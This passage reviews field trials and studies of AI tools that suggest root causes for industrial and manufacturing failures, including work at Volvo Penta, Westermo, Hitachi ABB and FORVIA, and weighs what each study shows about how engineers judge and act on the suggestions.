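| System | What the developers tested | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Alstom's causal model | Classification of root causes | None reported |
| Bahr and colleagues' FMEA graph | Retrieval of the right information | Ratings and times from ten people |
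| Fujiu and colleagues' maintenance records | Agreement with experts' lists for two failures | None, and no user interface yet |
| Plant Memory | Extraction of facts, and the most common cause of simulated failures | None |
| Condition Insight | Agreement with fixed rules, and support for its statements | Practitioners' comments and overrides |

Condition Insight comes closest, because people used it at work and sometimes overruled it. O'Donncha and colleagues write that these overrides mainly reflected local knowledge or planned changes in operations. This is encouraging because it suggests that people were correcting the tool with facts it lacked. But the paper doesn't report how many overrides there were, how many were right, or how often someone accepted an explanation that later proved wrong.

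## Trials and interviews in industrial quality and test departments

Several companies have let their own engineers try tools like these on real failures. The trials show how professional failure investigators react to a suggested cause and the material displayed with it. They show much less about how well the engineers judge the suggestions, because the researchers mostly asked a few participants for their opinions and had no comparison group that saw the same suggestions without explanations.

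### Five experts at Volvo Penta

An engineer using the Volvo Penta tool fills in four fields about a defect. The tool retrieves the ten closest old quality reports and keeps four, chosen partly by a language model's rating of how well each is written. It then passes the root cause analyses linked to those four reports to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which recommends one.

Kaneby and Norell first tested the tool without users. In the strictest version of the test, they took root cause analyses that each covered exactly two quality reports, entered one report and checked whether the search found the other, which it did 49.2% of the time. For 88 pairs where the search succeeded, the model recommended the right analysis 74.2% of the time on average over three runs. Together, these figures mean the tool gets from a new report to the right analysis in about 36% of cases.

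That result may be too pessimistic, since the test counts a retrieved report as a miss even if it's just as relevant as the one the researchers were looking for. It may also not apply well to Volvo Penta, which had too few records of its own, so Kaneby and Norell added records from a sister company in the truck business. Only 30 of the 1,141 reports in their wider retrieval test came from Volvo Penta.

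The model recommended the same analysis in all three runs for 65 of the 88 pairs. For the other 23, its recommendation changed when the same question was repeated. Vardi and Sedoc would say that those 23 recommendations have no warrant, but an engineer who runs the tool once can't tell which ones they are. The tool also displays four matches even when the archive contains nothing suitable, and it then often recommends a cause from an unrelated field.

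Five experts, all with more than two years in the field, then used the tool on two quality reports chosen by the project's main contact at the company.

| Question | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the four matches are relevant? (one answer per expert) | 3, 4, 3, 4, 0 | 1, 4, 4, 2, 2 |
| Is the recommended cause plausible? | 3 yes, 1 no, 1 couldn't tell | 5 yes |
| Is any other displayed cause plausible? | 4 yes, 1 no | 3 yes, 1 no, 1 gave no answer |
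| Would you investigate the recommended cause first? | 5 no | 2 yes, 2 no, 1 gave no answer |

Three of the experts found the recommended cause for the first report plausible, but none would have investigated it first. Most wanted to read all the displayed analyses and decide for themselves, and all wanted more information about the recommended analysis before making a final judgement. One said that under time pressure they would start with the recommended cause. This fits the view that over-reliance is a choice about how much effort to make. People probably appear more careful in a trial, where no customer is waiting, than they are at work.

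The expert who called the first recommendation implausible had noticed that details of the context in the old analysis didn't match those in the new report. An engineer has to make this comparison to decide whether a suggestion applies, and the expert made it from the old record. Kaneby and Norell don't report the true causes, so this doesn't show that seeing the source record led to a better judgment. The three experts who accepted the cause as plausible may have overlooked the mismatch or rightly considered it unimportant.

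The experts also said whether each part of the display increased their trust in the tool.

| What the tool displayed | Experts whose trust it increased |
|---|---|
| Summary of the expert's own input | 5 of 5 |
| Why the matching reports are similar | 2 of 5 |
| Alternative causes that the tool considered | 2 of 5 |
| Similarity score of the matches | 1 of 5 |
| Reasons for choosing the recommended cause | 0 of 5 |
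| Quality of the input text | 0 of 5 |
| Confidence in the tool's reading of the input | 0 of 5 |

The table doesn't support the claim in Kaneby and Norell's abstract that trust depends primarily on the system's ability to explain how it reaches its conclusions. The only item that all five experts valued was the summary, which explains nothing about the conclusion, and the explanation of the conclusion got no votes. In their discussion, they describe the summary as something users expect rather than something that builds trust, which is also hard to reconcile with five answers of "yes".

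The summary is the only item that experts can check completely and at once, because they know what they typed. The experts who saw no value in the reasons for a match said they could assess the matches themselves from the information on the screen. However, the question was about trust, so an explanation that helped an expert find a flaw in a suggestion would count as a "no" in this table if it reduced their trust, as it might well have done.

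### Two failed tests at Westermo

Westermo tests its network devices every night. When a test fails, staff search the logs of several devices to find out whether the fault is in the product, the test software or the test environment. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches these logs and uses GPT-5.4 to write a report. The report gives the most likely cause, a confidence level, the relevant log entries, the reasoning steps, suggested next steps, unverified assumptions and missing information.

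Volvo Penta's tool displays records of other machines, whereas Westermo's displays logs from the failure under investigation. A log entry can therefore be direct evidence about that failure. In the pump example, it corresponds to the leaking pump's torque log, not the report on the old pump.

Six practitioners rated reports on two real failures that the researchers hadn't used while developing the tool, then discussed the reports for about 80 minutes. Each failure had one report from a single AI agent and one from a team of agents with separate tasks. The practitioners preferred the single agent's report for one failure and the team's for the other, and generally noticed no systematic difference between the two designs. Individual ratings ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest for every quality except the reasoning.

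The practitioners repeatedly named the log entries as one of the most valuable parts of the report. They used the entries to find the relevant logs before they had judged the proposed cause, and the entries remained useful when they rejected it. The suggested next steps also helped them understand how the tool had interpreted the failure. They found the reasoning steps unnatural, and one said, "I probably cannot explain my own reasoning steps."

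Participants at Westermo also worried about plausible but wrong causes, which could keep influencing the investigation after they had put the report aside. If the tool describes something as normal, one participant said, "you might not even think about looking there." This is close to the effect Koehler described in people who explain a hypothesis, but the participants only raised it as a concern in a discussion, and nobody measured how often it happens.

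The participants suggested hiding the reasoning steps, assumptions and limitations until someone asks for them. Hiding the reasoning steps seems sensible, but hiding the assumptions is riskier because nobody has verified them.

 

If the pump report assumes normal clamping, the engineer needs to see this assumption before starting a repair. A tool could instead turn each unverified assumption into a next step, such as "measure the bolt torque".

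Jansson and colleagues had no independently established causes for the two failures, so their ratings of correctness reflect whether the reports seemed right. They also ran the tool 30 times per failure with each design and measured how often it reached the same conclusion. The single agent was about three times faster at half the cost. It was also more consistent, though they point out that a tool can reach the same wrong conclusion every time.

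### Reasons and confidence scores

Practitioners at both companies valued material they could check, such as a summary of their own words or an entry in a log, and saw little value in the tool's account of its reasoning. Fok and Weld's argument about verification predicts this, but a simpler explanation is that these practitioners were experienced and preferred to reach their own conclusions. At Volvo Penta, none of them wanted to know more about how the system worked.

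That lack of interest is a problem because Volvo Penta's ranking formula determines which four cases an engineer sees, and it ranks well-written reports higher. A badly written report of a swollen gasket could be left out in favour of a well-written report of low torque. Kaneby and Norell conclude that people who know the domain well should help design the ranking, since users won't examine it.

Confidence scores did badly in both trials. None of the Volvo Penta experts trusted the tool more because it expressed confidence in its reading of their input. The Westermo practitioners found the confidence values difficult to interpret, which is understandable because nobody had calibrated them, for example by checking how often "high" was right. The practitioners did want to see low or medium confidence early in the report, which would at least warn them.

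Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, studied how explanations should be written. Their system uses a network of linked facts about tasks, data and models to answer questions about machine-learning models for a robot that places screws. Twenty people who worked with AI rated eight answers meant for developers and eight meant for factory workers, giving middling to high marks for helpfulness and structure. They preferred a short summary first, with details available afterwards, and found some of the longer answers counterproductive.

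The researchers had already checked that the answers were correct, so the ratings measure only presentation. A wrong answer with a neat summary at the top might have scored just as well. The participants were AI professionals judging what would suit a worker, so their ratings are weak evidence of what workers need.

On a separate set of 24 difficult questions, the system treated a gap in its records as a fact about the work, which is a more serious fault for quality work. When asked which task was easier, it chose picking up screws over placing them, partly because its records linked no models to the picking task. In the same way, a tool might conclude that gaskets at this plant don't swell because no report mentions swelling.

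### Novices and experts

At Volvo Penta, people with less experience of a type of problem judged more of the retrieved reports relevant, while those who knew it well were more likely to dismiss some. At Westermo, practitioners saw little value in the reports for simple or familiar failures, but thought they could help newer colleagues or anyone facing an unfamiliar problem.

These observations suggest that the people with most to gain from a suggested cause may also be the least likely to notice that the old case doesn't match. Gentner and colleagues raised a similar possibility about people who lack the knowledge to recognise a sound analogy. But the Volvo Penta trial had only five participants and no correct answers to check their judgments against, so it can't show that the experts were right to be stricter. Some of the reports they dismissed may have been useful.

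Experienced staff at Westermo described reports on familiar failures as unnecessary rather than harmful. In the experiments with causal diagrams, however, correct information made people's decisions worse on familiar topics, and they had no obvious way of noticing this. An engineer's impression that they can ignore an unneeded explanation is therefore weak evidence that it does no harm.

Caglar compared two groups of learners during training in Lean Six Sigma, a method for improving processes. The group that used the 8D assistant worked faster, felt more confident in the method and was more satisfied than the group that worked conventionally. These results don't show whether the assistant's users found the right causes more often, and their greater confidence is a benefit only if they did. The study also compared having the whole system with not having it, so it can't isolate the effect of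 the explanations.

### A detailed trail behind a wrong label

Wang built a tool for warranty cases that gives a reviewer far more to inspect than a single label. It separates symptoms from repair actions, proposes up to three possible failures, compares the case with past ones, uses written rules and records each step. One rule is that a repair action alone must not determine the diagnosis.

A senior engineer had attributed 357 cases to the cylinder head gasket. The tool labelled 84.3% of them as gasket failures, compared with 29.4% for a single request to a language model. A tool that always answered "gasket" would have scored 100% on these cases, so the mixed set of 628 engine exchanges is a fairer test.

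| | Tool says gasket | Tool says something else or "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer attributed the case to the gasket | 315 | 18 |
| Engineer did not | 74 | 221 |

The tool's label matched the engineer's in 85.4% of these cases. It missed few gasket failures, but it also gave the gasket label to a quarter of the cases that the engineer had attributed to something else. Many of those records mentioned gaskets, coolant pressure or removal of the cylinder head. The tool assigned high confidence to some of them, and Wang advises treating this confidence as a cue for review rather than a probability.

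The written rules behind a label don't separate right from wrong labels very well either. They supported the tool's final decision in 438 cases, and 382 of those decisions (87%) were correct. The other 190 decisions had no such support, and 154 of them (81%) were correct, as calculated from the published totals. Seeing a supporting rule on the screen therefore justifies only slightly more confidence in the decision.

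Similar cases have a comparable weakness. Parts used in the repair account for 70% of the similarity score and the written description for 30%, but the parts list for an engine exchange may look much the same whichever component failed first. Wang acknowledges that "similarity is not causality".

The engineer's judgements are uncertain. One person reviewed the 357 cases in about eight hours, or 1.3 minutes each, and marked 125 of them as only "likely" gasket failures. Nobody inspected the engines to confirm the causes. Some of the tool's answers may therefore have been wrongly counted as errors or as successes. Wang leaves the question of whether engineers find the displayed signals and retrieved cases useful to future work.

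### Turning an explanation into an experiment

A field study at a chip factory physically tested what an explanation had suggested. For *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with Hitachi ABB in Lenzburg, Switzerland, where a transistor chip goes through 200 processes. They trained a model on 3,614 measurements from each of 1,197 production batches to predict the yield, the share of chips that pass inspection.

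They explained the model with SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs. If *f*(*x*) is the predicted yield for a batch, then

*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the average prediction, and every other φ is the amount that one measurement adds to or subtracts from it. To rank the processes, the researchers averaged the absolute value of each measurement's contribution over all batches, then added up the averages for each process. An implantation process scored highest, at 4.18, followed by an etching process, at 2.30. The factory's engineers suggested that the choice of machine might be responsible, and the model associated one machine in each process with better yields.

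SHAP values are a system rationale, since they describe the model. Hitachi ABB tested whether the machines really affected the chips by dividing a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six and treating them identically except in these two processes. The yields below are scaled from 0 to 100 to hide the company's real figures.

| Machines used | Yield |
|---|---|
| Poor machine in both processes | 38.2 |
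| Better machine for implantation only | 50.6 |
| Better machine for etching only | 85.7 |
| Better machine in both | 86.0 |

This is good evidence that the choice of machine affected this batch, because the wafers' other processing was the same. The gain of nearly 48 points is the difference between the worst machines and the best. Using both better machines reduced losses by 21.7% compared with the factory's average yield.

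The experiment also shows why an explanation based on past data can misrank causes in a particular case. The model ranked implantation first, but changing the etching machine helped this batch far more. Senoner and colleagues explain that the poor implantation machines had been used more often in the past, which increased their share of historical losses. Plant Memory has the same weakness because it ranks causes by their record in past failures.

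After seeing the results, the factory's experts suggested that the poor implantation machines tended to release particles and that the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratched the wafers. The model had shown them where to look, much as the heatmap did for circuit boards, and they used their knowledge of the machines to explain the physical causes.

Hitachi ABB then applied the method to another chip and changed two etching processes. Losses in July and August 2020 were 51.3% lower than from February to June. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, given thousands of chips a day. But there was no comparison group over the same months, so other changes in the factory could have contributed. Yield might also have improved without any intervention, because the company chose this chip for its low yield, and an unusually poor period is often followed by a better one.

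The study didn't compare engineers with and without explanations, so neither result shows that explanations helped them judge advice. But it does show that an explanation can produce an idea worth testing, since the company's usual tools hadn't identified the two processes behind the later improvement. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a similar case at another semiconductor manufacturer, where a simple decision tree highlighted certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer controlled some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

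When a pump leaks, a quality department can often swap one part or restore one setting and see whether the failure stops. This provides much better evidence than more explanation, and it doesn't require a four-group trial, which most departments can't run on a leaking pump.

### Recording decisions and outcomes

The pilot of the 8D assistant is one of the few trials to measure results at work. Caglar reports that, at five workstations, staff spent an average of about 19 minutes less on each failure, and similar failures tended to recur less often. The time saved was worth an estimated €60,940 a year.

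Recurrence is a more informative measure than time saved, because a failure is likely to return if the team has treated the wrong cause. An engineer who wrongly blames the bolts and closes the report still saves time. But Caglar gives no figure for the drop in recurrence. The pilot also introduced guided problem-solving along with the suggestions, so the suggestions may not have caused the improvement. Other developers could copy how the system takes the user through a structured investigation when it finds no sufficiently similar case, instead of showing a poor match.

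A tool at the car-parts supplier FORVIA comes closest to recording whether users think a suggestion applies. *Fountain* (Kumar, Fuchs and Spindler, 2023) describes how it helps employees who want to depart from an approved design or process, for example because a material is unavailable. The employee describes the change, and the tool lists failures it could lead to, with their causes from FMEA tables and related warranty claims. The employee can then use the causes to judge whether each failure could happen.

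Matching the descriptions was difficult. Every general-purpose language model the researchers tried gave its highest similarity score to the pair "Temperature requirements not fulfilled" and "Thermal load is within limits", which have nearly opposite meanings. A search with this fault could match a report of normal torque with one of low torque. Further training on the company's own text, including sentences with negation, largely corrected the problem in the researchers' examples.

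Three experts then judged whether the recommendations applied to 77 proposed changes. They considered every recommendation useful for 33 changes, only some useful for 29, and none useful for 15. One expert judged 59 of the 77 changes and found nothing useful for 14% of them, compared with 39% for the other two experts combined. In a later test, users marked 34 recommendations as useful and 20 as not useful. Some of these votes contradicted each other, and because voting was anonymous, it was impossible to tell whether one person had changed their mind.

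These are users' judgements rather than correct answers, and every user could see the causes. Users did ask for a valuable addition, which now lets them copy a suggested failure into the official risk assessment and write why it isn't relevant. If the company keeps these notes, it will have a record of each rejection and its reason from people doing their normal work, which none of the laboratory experiments could collect.

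*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) describes an assistant that searches operators' problem reports after software and a person have validated them. The report form has optional fields for a chain of "why" questions, because operators often struggled to find the root cause. In *Accelerating Incident Intelligence*, Subramanian and Zhou used expert feedback to improve a search of past automotive incidents, and a relevant incident then appeared in the top five results 11.2% more often. This figure doesn't measure how engineers used the results.

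None of these projects reports which suggestions engineers accepted, which they rejected and what the cause turned out to be. FORVIA already has much of the data needed for such a record, since its tool contains warranty claims. If an employee dismissed a leak as irrelevant to a change of material and customers later reported that leak, the company could trace it back to the dismissed warning.

Accepted warnings are harder to score. If the employee adds an inspection because of the warning and no leaks follow, it is unclear whether the inspection prevented them or the new material would not have leaked anyway.
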